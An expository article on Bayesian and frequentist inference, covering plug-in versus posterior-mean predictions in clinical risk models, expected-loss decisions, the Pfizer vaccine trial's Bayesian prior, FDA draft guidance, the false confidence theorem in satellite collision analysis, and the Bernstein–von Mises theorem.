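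Another answer to the paradox, Savage's, keeps the probability for a single throw at 1/2 in both situations, so the amount of evidence affects only predictions about several throws. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* develops a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which a probability can be a range whose width measures how much evidence there is. Zappia, who documented the letters from Savage's papers at Yale, notes in *Paradox?* (2020) that Savage was not hostile to a more general theory, though Popper's argument did not convince him.

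### Why a decision to treat depends on the mean risk

Doctors make predictions about single events, so for them the choice between a plug-in prediction and an average comes down to the centre. Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise die brings a benefit B, and that treating a patient who would survive anyway does harm C. If the patient's risk of dying is r, the expected gain from treatment is

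r × B − (1 − r) × C.

This is positive when r is greater than C/(B + C), the treatment threshold. A threshold of 2% means the benefit is 49 times the harm.

When r is uncertain, we average this gain over the posterior. The gain is linear in r, so its average equals the gain at the posterior mean of r. The doctor should therefore treat if the posterior mean is above the threshold. The spread of the posterior does not affect this choice, although a wide posterior can be a good reason to order another test before choosing.

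The plug-in risk from a logistic regression usually differs from the posterior mean risk. The posterior for a patient's log-odds is often close to normal and centred on the plug-in value, but equal distances in log-odds are unequal distances in risk. Sadatsafavi and Riley use a sample of 500 patients to estimate the risk that Sam, a 61-year-old with a heart attack, will die within 30 days. With a flat prior, the plug-in risk is 0.032 and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.011 to 0.085. The ends of the interval are about equally far from 0.032 in log-odds, but the upper end is much farther away in risk, so the posterior mean risk is higher, at 0.036.

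In general, when the posterior is centred on the plug-in log-odds, averaging moves the predicted risk towards one half. David MacKay's approximation divides the plug-in log-odds by √(1 + πs²/8), where s is the posterior standard deviation of the log-odds, and converts the result back to a risk. This comes close to the averaged risk, and for Sam it gives 0.037.

The choice of prior changed Sam's predicted risk more than averaging did. Averaging added 0.004 to the risk under each of the four priors that Sadatsafavi and Riley tried, while the plug-in risk ranged from 0.032 to 0.044 across those priors. With a treatment threshold of 0.04, Sam would be treated under some of these methods but not others.

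Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a patient who would choose a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gave 0.051. To measure the uncertainty, they used bootstrapping, which refits the model to many samples drawn at random from the original data. This gave risks with a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.043, so the recommendation changed to no biopsy. The mean was further from one half than the original estimate because refitting the model shifted the centre of the distribution as well as showing its spread. Such reversals mainly affect patients whose risk is close to the threshold.

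### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

To find out how much this matters over many patients, Sadatsafavi and Riley used records from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of emergency treatments for heart attacks. The data cover 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. The researchers drew random samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients; a sample of 250 contains only about 17 deaths. They fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors, such as age and pulse rate, to each sample and tested its predictions on the patients left out. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

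For each of four priors, they compared the plug-in risk, which uses the single most probable set of coefficients, with the posterior mean risk. The priors were flat, Jeffreys, log-F(2, 2), and a "Bayesian ridge" that gives all the slopes a normal prior and estimates its width from the data.

The predictions were judged by net benefit, which counts the treated patients who would otherwise have died and subtracts the unnecessary treatments, weighted by the harm implied by the threshold. The score is the difference between the model's net benefit and that of the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one, divided by the death rate. A negative score means doctors would do better to ignore the model.

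With 250 patients, a flat prior and a 2% threshold, the plug-in predictions scored −0.019 and the posterior means scored 0.022. The gain of 0.040 is equivalent to treating, in every 1,000 patients, about 3 more who would otherwise have died, without treating any more patients unnecessarily. Under the Jeffreys prior the gain was only 0.008.

Sadatsafavi and Riley also expressed the gain as the number of patients that the plug-in method would need to match the posterior mean. They estimated this number from a curve relating net benefit to sample size, so it is approximate. The table gives it for the 2% threshold.

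| Prior | Sample of 250 | Sample of 500 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| log-F(2, 2) | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Bayesian ridge | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

With a flat prior and 250 patients, averaging over the posterior helped more than doubling the sample would. With 1,000 patients, it helped only as much as adding 39% more patients, and the gain in net benefit fell from 0.040 to 0.003. The gains were also smaller at higher thresholds. With the same prior and 250 patients, the equivalent sample size was 369 at a 5% threshold and 273 at 10%.

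The figure of 520 reflects how poorly unpenalised maximum likelihood did with so few deaths. The plug-in prediction under the Jeffreys prior, which is Firth's correction, scored 0.014. Using a better single estimate, without any averaging, therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement from −0.019 to 0.022.

With a flat prior and small samples, however, the posterior mean had a larger squared error than the plug-in prediction. A likely reason is separation. A sample of 250 includes only about nine patients whose heart attack was in one of the rarer locations, and often none of them dies. The data then put no lower limit on the slope for that location. The plug-in risk for these patients is close to 0, but averaging over a very wide range of slopes can give a risk near one half, which is much further from the truth. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a proper prior unless the sample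 is very large.

The calibration results were also mixed. Maximum likelihood makes total predicted deaths match the observed total in the sample used to fit the model, but its predicted risks for individuals were too extreme. The posterior means were less extreme, but their total was less accurate.

In a second set of simulations, Sadatsafavi and Riley generated artificial patients, so they knew every true risk. Posterior means again did better at low and middle thresholds. At the highest threshold, which a quarter of the patients exceeded, the plug-in predictions did slightly better under all four priors. However, when a ridge model was fitted with exact Bayesian computation instead of a normal approximation, its posterior means did better than every plug-in prediction at that threshold. Its prior also suited the artificial patients well, because it treated all the slopes alike and the true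 slopes came from a single distribution.

### When is the plug-in prediction provably worse?

John Aitchison proved in 1975 that no prediction beats the posterior predictive distribution on average. These simulation results might seem to conflict with his theorem, but it depends on three assumptions. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) lists them: the prior must be proper, the average must be over parameter values drawn from that prior, and error must be measured by the Kullback–Leibler loss, which is the expected log score of the prediction minus that of the true distribution.

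If the true parameter value is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from the model, then future observations, given the data, follow the posterior predictive distribution. Any other predictive distribution therefore has a worse log score on average, for the same reason that the expected log-likelihood peaks at the true parameter value. The simulations did not meet these assumptions, because the true risks were not drawn from the analysts' priors.

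Polson and Zantedeschi extend this argument to every strictly proper score, one for which a forecaster does best on average only by reporting the actual distribution. The penalty for plugging in a single value can be small. After 2 heads in 5 throws with a Jeffreys prior, plugging in the posterior mean to predict whether the next two throws will both land tails worsens the expected log score by 0.0026. Predicting whether the next four will all land tails this way worsens it by 0.021.

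They also state that the posterior predictive distribution does better at every value of θ between 0 and 1. That claim is false, and their proof covers only the average over the prior. If a fair coin has landed heads once and the analyst uses a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3.

| Next two throws | True chance | Plug-in, posterior mean | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
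| Two heads | 1/4 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Head, then tail | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Tail, then head | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

The plug-in prediction does better, with an expected log score of 1.504 compared with 1.517 for the posterior predictive. By symmetry, the same holds if the first throw lands tails. For a coin known to be nearly fair, a flat prior is a poor choice, and averaging over it can make the prediction worse.

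In one important case, the plug-in prediction is worse whatever the true value is. Suppose we have n measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and want to predict the next one. The plug-in prediction is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean with variance 1. But the sample mean varies around the true mean with variance 1/n, so the difference between the next measurement and the sample mean has variance 1 + 1/n. The posterior predictive distribution from a flat prior has exactly this variance.

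The expected Kullback–Leibler loss is 1/(2n) for the plug-in prediction and ½ log(1 + 1/n) for the posterior predictive. Because log(1 + x) is less than x for every positive x, the plug-in loss is always larger, whatever the true mean. With one measurement the losses are 0.5 and 0.35, and with a hundred they are almost equal.

The plug-in prediction is too narrow, so its ranges contain the next measurement less often than they should. A 95% plug-in range contains it about 93% of the time with five measurements and about 89% with two. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) attributes this shortfall to ignoring the sampling error in the estimate, and notes that under certain conditions the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of measurements.

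An analyst who uses maximum likelihood can correct the plug-in range without a prior. In 1975, David Cox proposed adjusting the range until it contains future observations as often as it should. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) applies this idea to forecasts of how many events will occur. For the normal mean, widening the range by a factor of √(1 + 1/n) makes its coverage exact and gives the same range as the flat prior.

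Brown and colleagues show that with one or two unknown means, no other prediction does at least as well as the flat prior's at every parameter value and better at some. Fumiyasu Komaki proved in 2001 that with three or more means, a prior that gives more weight to values near a chosen point yields a better prediction than the flat prior at every parameter value. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* identifies a wide class of priors with this advantage.

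Which prediction is better also depends on the measure of error. Kullback–Leibler loss averages over what actually happens, so it heavily penalises giving too little probability to real outcomes. Reverse Kullback–Leibler loss averages over what was predicted, so it penalises giving probability to outcomes that rarely occur. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) shows that for a broad class of models, the best Bayesian prediction under the reverse loss is itself a plug-in. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 and a flat prior, it plugs in the average log-odds instead of the average chance of heads.

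These results assume that the model is right. McLatchie and colleagues dropped that assumption and raised the likelihood to various powers before applying Bayes' theorem. A high power makes the posterior narrower, so its prediction approaches the plug-in prediction. In samples of moderate size, the power made almost no difference to predictive accuracy, whether or not the model was right, although for coin-like data it still mattered in some samples of 100. If the model is wrong, both predictions approach that of the model's best-fitting member as the data accumulate, and averaging over the parameter does not correct the remaining error.

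## How is a posterior used to reach a conclusion?

A posterior is a whole curve, but a hospital has to decide whether to adopt an operation, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug. To reach a conclusion, an analyst can report a range that holds most of the probability, calculate the probability that the unknown quantity exceeds a threshold, or choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Maximum likelihood has a comparable method for each, but the resulting numbers mean different things.

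### Intervals and thresholds

For the coin with 7 heads in 10 throws and a flat prior, the equal-tailed 95% credible interval is 0.39 to 0.89, with 2.5% of the probability beyond each end. Because the posterior is lopsided, the shortest range that holds 95% is slightly different, at 0.41 to 0.91. The equal-tailed limits can be converted directly to odds or any other scale, and 2.5% of the probability will still lie beyond each one. The shortest range has to be recalculated for each scale, because a range that is shortest on one scale may not be shortest on another.

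People often check whether a value of interest lies inside an interval. Here 0.5 lies inside both credible intervals and the approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.98. The 95% is roughly how often intervals built this way would contain the true value, not the probability that this one does. The check is crude because it treats a value just inside the limit like one at the centre.

A threshold probability, such as the posterior probability of 0.887 that the coin favours heads, uses more of the curve. The usual maximum likelihood counterpart is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the highest likelihood with the likelihood at the value being tested. The likelihood at 0.7 is 2.28 times the likelihood at 0.5, and twice the logarithm of this ratio is 1.65. For a fair coin and a large number of throws, that quantity exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples, so 7 heads in 10 is not enough to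 reject fairness at the usual 5% level. The cutoff is approximate for ten throws, but an exact count leads to the same conclusion, because a fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, 34% of the time.

The 34% describes what fair coins do over many sets of ten throws, whereas the posterior probability of 0.113 that the coin doesn't favour heads is about this coin and depends on the prior. A flat prior gives exact fairness a probability of zero, so an analyst who wants to test it needs a prior with a lump of probability at 0.5. The resulting posterior can conflict sharply with the significance test, which is known as Lindley's paradox.

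### Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss

Neither an interval nor a threshold probability accounts for the loss from being wrong. Suppose Allied planners have captured tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60 and must decide how many tanks to prepare for. Each tank they prepare for that doesn't exist adds a loss of 1 unit, and each tank they meet but haven't prepared for adds a loss of 9.

Raising the figure from n to n + 1 wastes 1 unit if there are n tanks or fewer, and saves 9 units if there are more. The increase is worthwhile as long as

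9 × P(more than n tanks) > P(n tanks or fewer),

which means as long as the probability of more than n tanks is above one tenth. With a flat prior over the number of tanks, this probability is 32,509 divided by the number of ways to choose three tanks from n. It is 0.102 for n = 125 and just under 0.100 for n = 126, so the planners should prepare for 126 tanks.

| Tanks prepared for | Where the figure comes from | Average shortfall | Average excess | Expected loss |
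|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Maximum likelihood estimate | 28.5 | 0 | 256.5 |
| 75 | Posterior median | 18.1 | 4.6 | 167.0 |
| 89 | Posterior mean, rounded up | 12.7 | 13.2 | 127.9 |
| 126 | Lowest expected loss | 6.3 | 43.8 | 100.4 |

The best figure is more than twice the most likely number of tanks. Preparing for 60 never wastes anything, but its expected loss is over two and a half times that of the best figure. The best figure also depends on the prior, and falls to 105 if the prior is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of tanks.

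The likelihood alone does not supply the weights for averaging the losses. Planners without a prior could use the exact 95% upper limit of 125, but it is close to 126 only by coincidence, because the 95% level does not depend on their losses. They could also compare rules, such as "prepare for 1.6 times the highest number seen", by average loss over repeated samples. That average depends on the true number of tanks, and no rule is best for every possible total.

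When there are only two actions and each mistake has a fixed loss, the choice depends on whether a posterior probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to switch to a new drug that has cured 7 of 10 patients, when its standard drug cures 60%. The maximum likelihood estimate of the cure rate is higher for the new drug, and with a flat prior the probability that the new drug is better is 0.70. If wrongly switching is four times as bad as wrongly staying, the expected loss is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 for switching and 0.70 for staying, so the hospital should stay. If wrongly switching is k times as bad, the hospital should switch only when the probability that the new drug is better exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 here.

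### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech used a threshold probability to judge their COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020) reports that the main part of the trial had 43,651 participants, half assigned to the vaccine and half to a placebo. By 14 November, 170 participants with no sign of earlier infection had developed COVID-19 at least seven days after their second dose, eight in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

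Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine reduces the rate of illness. With groups of equal size, its maximum likelihood estimate is 1 − 8/162, or about 95%.

The companies put the prior on θ, the chance that any given case comes from the vaccine group, rather than directly on efficacy. A vaccine with no effect has θ = 0.5, and a vaccine with 30% efficacy has θ = 0.7/1.7 ≈ 0.412. The protocol set the prior at Beta(0.700102, 1). Adding 8 vaccine cases and 162 placebo cases gives the posterior Beta(8.700102, 163). In *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, Ji and Yuan (2026) converted this posterior back to efficacy and also tried other priors.

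| Analysis | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates, exact confidence interval | 95.0% | 90.0% to 97.9% |
| Protocol's prior, Beta(0.700102, 1) | 94.6% (posterior mean) | 90.3% to 97.6% |
| Same mean but a tenth of the weight | 95.0% (posterior mean) | 90.8% to 97.9% |
| Improper prior with no pseudo-counts | 95.0% (posterior mean) | 90.9% to 97.9% |

Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) defined success at the final analysis as a posterior probability above 98.6% that efficacy was above 30%. Ji and Yuan put this probability above 99.99%, and the probability that efficacy was above 90% at 98%. The likelihood-ratio test is just as decisive, since the likelihood at the maximum likelihood estimate is about 10²⁶ times the likelihood at 30% efficacy.

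The 98.6% threshold came from a frequentist requirement. The plan limited the chance of declaring success for a vaccine with only 30% efficacy to 2.5%, and it allowed for early analyses at 62, 92 and 120 cases before the final one at 164. Each early analysis adds another chance of wrongly declaring success, so the designers set a stricter threshold at every analysis than they would have for a single one. They ran only one early analysis, at 94 cases. For the trial to succeed at 164 cases, at most 53 could have been in the vaccine group, an estimated efficacy of 52%. A vaccine with 30% efficacy would achieve that about 1.3% of the time.

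A purely frequentist plan led to almost the same threshold. AstraZeneca and Oxford University gave their vaccine to two people for each one on placebo, and tested the hypothesis that efficacy was 30% or lower. In *A Vaccine Trial from A to Z*, Senn (2020) calculated that with 150 cases they could reject this hypothesis if at most 75 were in the vaccine group, which means an estimated efficacy of at least 50%.

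Senn (2021) traced the figure 0.700102 in the prior to a choice of convenience. The designers apparently started from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and changed the first number until the mean of θ matched 30% efficacy, which the protocol described as pessimistic. Senn thinks the prior "clearly does not reflect what anybody believed". It gives a probability of 0.38 that the vaccine makes COVID-19 more likely, and 0.54 that efficacy is above 30%, which is not obviously pessimistic. The mean matches 30% only on the scale of θ. On the efficacy scale, the median is 41% and the mean is minus infinity, because efficacy has no lower limit.

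None of this affected the result, because the prior counts for less than two cases out of 170. A reader of Senn's post recalled Fisher's question of why a prior is in the reasoning if one could leave it out. One answer is that it allows a direct statement about the vaccine, but the companies made little use of that. Ji and Yuan point out that the main publication called its credible interval a confidence interval and gave the posterior probabilities only in its discussion section. They recommend abbreviating Bayesian intervals as "BI" so that "CI" can keep its usual meaning.

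### The FDA's draft guidance

The US regulator has since described how companies could define success this way for other drugs. In the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the typical criterion is

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the true size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability that the trial has to reach. In the vaccine trial, a was 30% efficacy and c was 98.6% at the final analysis.

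The draft describes several ways to choose the threshold c. One is to set it so that a drug with no benefit succeeds at most 2.5% of the time. For a trial with a single analysis, a normally distributed estimate and a flat prior, the posterior probability of a benefit equals one minus the one-sided p-value, so c = 0.975 gives a rate of exactly 2.5%. For complicated designs, companies simulate many trials of a drug with no benefit and raise c until at most 2.5% of them succeed.

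If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the company and the agency can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. If the probability that the drug works is 0.98, the probability that it doesn't is 0.02, and they judge whether that is low enough for the disease. The draft also allows criteria that weigh benefits against risks, including ones that minimise expected loss. If approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as refusing a useful one, the threshold c should be 39/40, or 0.975. For a fatal disease with no other treatment, the ratio might be 4, and c would be 0.8.

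Control of false positives remains the natural standard for trials with uninformative priors and for complex adaptive designs, which can change as results come in, though the draft says only that calibration "may be appropriate" or useful there. In other trials, a company can skip calibration if the agency agrees. According to the draft, this is likely mainly in trials that borrow information from other studies.

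The two standards conflict when a trial borrows information from earlier trials. Suppose trials in adults put a drug's effect two standard errors above zero, and a new trial in children is just as precise. If the prior treats the adult results as fully relevant, the posterior mean is the average of the two estimates. The posterior probability of a benefit then exceeds 0.975 whenever the children's estimate is more than 0.77 standard errors above zero. A drug that does nothing for children would pass this test 22% of the time, almost nine times the usual limit of 2.5%.

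But if the prior is right, only 2.3% of such drugs do nothing for children, and about 0.4% of successful trials would be of useless drugs. The 22% matters if the adult results are a poor guide to children. The disagreement is about how far to trust the prior, and changing c cannot resolve it.

Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, give a formula for the share of successful trials in which the drug is ineffective. It depends on the false positive rate, the power, and the proportion of tested drugs that work. With a false positive rate of 2.5% and power of 80%, the share is 3% if half of the drugs work and 22% if one in ten does. A 2.5% false positive rate therefore doesn't limit wrong approvals to 2.5% of all approvals. Yang and colleagues still want strict error control, because a regulator has to approve or refuse.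 They argue that, whatever the reasoning behind the success threshold c, the company should show that decision errors stay within limits agreed beforehand.

Gelman and colleagues welcome the draft but find its advice on success criteria less concrete than its advice on priors, and they want companies and the FDA to agree on the criteria in advance. They also want the data model scrutinized as closely as the prior. More broadly, they propose that the FDA use Bayesian methods for its own decisions. In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's influenza vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults, and reversed the decision a week later. Gelman and colleagues think that a reanalysis using the many earlier influenza vaccine trials could have addressed the question without a new trial.

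One of the three, Witold Więcek, had been less enthusiastic in a blog post soon after the draft appeared. He was disappointed to see calibration to false positives listed first. The passage on expected loss is a single paragraph, and he found it hard to imagine a company building a trial on it. One reader of the post thought that calibrating to false positives missed the point, since no treatment has an effect of exactly zero. Another objected to the phrase "chance of ineffectiveness", because a probability based on a prior that summarises beliefs is itself a state of belief.

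Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the FDA's draft guidance as a demand that companies justify their analyses with explicit criteria, defensible priors, error rates worked out in advance and computations that reviewers can check. The comment period ended on 13 March 2026, and the FDA's short summary of the guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), still carried the label "draft guidance" in May. Even a final version would not bind companies or the FDA.

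### Worse data, lower risk

These uses all depend on a statement's posterior probability being a reasonable guide to whether it is true. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) warn in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that a posterior can regularly give a high probability to a false statement. Their main example is a decision that satellite operators routinely make.

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators use imperfect tracking data to estimate how far apart they will be and decide whether to move one of them. With a flat prior and normal errors, the posterior for one satellite's position relative to the other is a normal distribution centred on the measured position. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius, so the collision probability is the share of the posterior inside a disc of that radius around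 the other satellite.

| Tracking error, in combined radii | Collision probability if the measured distance is 5 combined radii | Highest collision probability that any measurement can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.002% | 0.002% |

As the tracking error grows, the collision probability first rises, because the posterior spreads out far enough to reach the disc. It then falls, because the same total probability covers a larger area while the disc stays the same size. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. Taken at face value, it means that an operator could make a satellite safer by tracking it less accurately.

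The last column shows the more serious problem. When the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed probability that they will miss is at least 99.5%, even if they are heading straight for each other. Errors this large are common, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

Operators know that these probabilities run low, and some react to very small ones. A NASA group treats any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule would flag an impending head-on collision 91% of the time when the error is ten times the objects' combined radius, and 65% of the time when it is twenty times. The rule would never flag the collision if the error were more than about 34 times the combined radius, which is about 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of five metres.

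Dilution doesn't make sense here, because the satellites' paths are fixed and only the measurements vary. It would make sense if the satellites themselves moved at random, since a tumbling satellite with a faulty thruster is less likely to hit its target if the thruster fires more erratically. Balch and colleagues blame dilution on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. When poor data give little support to "they will collide", the rule forces strong support for "they will miss".

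### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any posterior whose density has no infinite spikes, and any true parameter value, there is a false statement to which the posterior gives a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of samples. The same holds if either 99% is replaced by any other level below 100%.

The proof takes a small interval around the true value. Because the density is limited in height, a narrow enough interval has little probability whatever the data, so the false statement that the parameter lies outside it has a high probability. For example, suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.7, and consider the statement that it is not between 0.699 and 0.701. With a flat prior and ten throws, the posterior density at 0.7 is at most 2.94, so the interval has at most about 0.6% of the probability. The false statement therefore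 has a probability of over 99%, whatever the number of heads.

For the coin this is harmless, since nobody would act on such a statement. The theorem guarantees that such false statements exist, but not that they matter in practice. They matter to satellite operators because the small region that gets too little probability represents a collision. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter.

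A Bayesian can reply that the theorem is about how often the report misleads for a fixed true value, whereas an operator needs to know how often satellites collide after a given report. If the true positions were spread as evenly as the flat prior assumes, about 0.5% of encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5% would end in a collision. The computed probabilities would be correct on average, even though nearly every collision would follow a reassuring report. A false positive rate differs from the share of approvals that are wrong in the same way.

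Unequal losses don't fully solve the operator's problem, however. If the loss from a collision is 1,000 times the loss from a manoeuvre, the operator should move whenever the collision probability exceeds 0.001. With a tracking error above 22 combined radii, no measurement can produce a probability that high, so the operator would never move. The sensible response is to get better data while there is time, as Balch and colleagues also advise.

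Their rule is to draw a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and to move a satellite whenever the two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. A region four standard errors in radius holds the true position about 99.9% of the time, so if operators always follow the rule, at most about 0.23% of encounters should end in a collision. This bound assumes that the errors are unbiased and close to normal. The rule also ignores the cost of moving, and when the data are poor, the regions are large and meet often, which leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres.

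### Would a confidence distribution do better?

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed about the satellites but blamed the Bayesian calculation rather than probability distributions in general. They recommended a confidence distribution, a frequentist curve that looks like a posterior but has one-sided limits that cover the true value as often as stated. Their confidence that two satellites will collide is the probability of measuring a distance at least as large as the one observed if the satellites were exactly one combined radius apart.

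A simulation compared the Bayesian posterior with a confidence distribution for two satellites 1.99 units apart with a combined radius of 2, so they would just touch. Over 100,000 simulated measurements at each level of tracking error, the average posterior probability of a miss rose as the error grew. Once the error exceeds about 6.2 units, every possible measurement gives a posterior probability of a miss above 95%. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of samples, whatever the tracking error.

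In one of their examples the measured distance is 5 and the tracking error is 2.5. The flat prior gives a posterior median of 5.61, above the measured distance, because a prior that is flat over the plane gives far more weight to large distances than to small ones. The 90% credible interval, 2.01 to 9.57, just excludes the true distance. The confidence distribution has a median of 4.29 and a 90% interval of 0 to 8.63. It gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the posterior probability of a collision is just under 5%.

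That curve is also odd, because it gives 13.5% confidence to a distance of exactly zero. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defends this lump at zero as an advantage for decisions about collisions, because it prevents dilution. Few people, though, would read the lump as a literal belief that the two centres will coincide.

The original team rejected the broader claim in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021), showing that the theorem applies to confidence distributions as well. If the true distance is 2, the statement that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5 is false, yet in their simulations the confidence distribution tended to give it high confidence. A confidence distribution's guarantee covers only one-sided statements, such as "the distance is less than 2". Martin and colleagues concede that satellite operators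 need this kind of statement, so the proposal works for collisions. But anyone with a different question about the same satellites would need to construct a new curve.

Their alternative drops the rule that support for a statement and support for its opposite add up to 1. Each possible distance gets a plausibility, which is 1 at the median of the confidence distribution and falls towards the tails. The support for a statement is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any distance that would make it false. In the example with a measured distance of 5, this gives support of 0.56 for a miss and 0 for a collision, and leaves 0.44 uncommitted. This removes the false assurance of safety, but the operator no longer has a single collision probability to multiply by the cost of a collision. The expected loss from staying on course could be anything from zero to 0.44 times that cost, so minimising it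 identifies one best action only if a manoeuvre costs more than the top of that range.

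## Do the two answers agree once there are enough data?

After 70 heads in 100 throws, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.046 and the posterior standard deviation from a flat prior is 0.045. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, named after the mathematicians Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises, shows that this agreement is general. It requires a correct and smooth model, a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data accumulate, and a prior whose density is continuous and above zero around the true value θ₀. After n independent observations, then,

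posterior of θ ≈ normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n × I(θ₀)),

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and I(θ₀) is the Fisher information in one observation. To make "≈" precise, take any set of values of θ and compare the probabilities that the two distributions give it. The largest difference over all such sets, called the total variation distance, approaches zero as n grows.

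The maximum likelihood estimate varies around θ₀ with the same variance from sample to sample, so a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of large samples, as a 95% confidence interval does. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, describes the theorem as a frequentist view of Bayesian inference because the true value is fixed and the data vary.

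The two answers agree because the likelihood narrows as data accumulate, while the prior stays the same. With many observations, nearly all of the likelihood's area lies within a few standard errors of its peak. Over that short range, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola and any smooth prior is close to constant, so multiplying by the prior hardly changes the likelihood's shape.

The table compares 95% intervals for the coin. The last column uses the prior with pseudo-counts of 20 heads and 20 tails.

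| Heads | Normal curve around the maximum likelihood estimate | Posterior, flat prior | Posterior, Beta(20, 20) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in 100 | 0.610 to 0.790 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.562 to 0.720 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.672 to 0.728 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.664 to 0.720 |
| 7,000 in 10,000 | 0.691 to 0.709 | 0.691 to 0.709 | 0.690 to 0.708 |

With the flat prior, the ends of the interval are within 0.01 of those given by the normal curve after 100 throws. With the stronger prior, the posterior mean is 1.2 standard errors below the estimate after 100 throws and 0.2 standard errors below it after 10,000. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives the general rule that the prior's effect on the posterior mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

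The agreement is weaker for very improbable values. After 70 heads in 100, the flat-prior posterior gives a chance of about 1 in 36,000 that θ is below one half, and the normal curve gives about 1 in 160,000. Both probabilities are so small that the difference barely affects the total variation distance, but it could matter to someone estimating the probability of a rare disaster.

### Fisher's inference and Savage's reply

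Defenders of the flat prior pointed out that an inaccurate prior does little harm in a large sample. Fisher replied in 1934 that if the prior's form makes no difference, we may ask "what the expression is doing in our reasoning at all", and whether we could draw the same inferences without it.

Stigler found Savage's answer in a recording that Savage made for a colleague in October 1957. Savage remembered Fisher's argument, but Fisher denied ever making it until Robert Schlaifer found the passage. Savage thought the argument invalid because how quickly data outweigh a prior depends on the prior. For example, he was firmly convinced that extrasensory perception does not exist, so he would need a tremendous amount of data to be persuaded otherwise.

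Suppose a subject who claims to predict coin throws is either guessing, and right half the time, or has a real ability, and is right 60% of the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.8. If the subject keeps getting 60% right, every ten predictions multiply the odds by about 1.22. Someone who initially gave the ability a probability of 1 in 100 reaches even odds after about 230 predictions. Starting from 1 in a million takes about 690 predictions, and from 1 in a trillion about 1,370.

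Fisher was right that in a large enough sample the likelihood alone gives nearly the same interval as a Bayesian analysis with any reasonable prior. But how large the sample must be depends on the prior, which Fisher wanted to drop. In some problems, the prior continues to affect the answer no matter how large the sample is.

### How many observations are enough?

The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular sample. Katsevich proved a version that does. For a large family of models that includes logistic regression, the total variation distance is at most about

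c × d/√n,

where d is the number of parameters and c depends on the model. The number of observations therefore has to be much larger than d². Earlier proofs needed it to be much larger than d³, so for 100 parameters the benchmark fell from a million observations to 10,000. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) reports that the dependence on d and n in bounds of this kind cannot be improved in general, but stresses that the requirement still varies between models. If the parameters are the probabilities of 101 possible outcomes, for instance, c grows as the rarest outcome becomes rarer, and the benchmark goes back up to at least a million.

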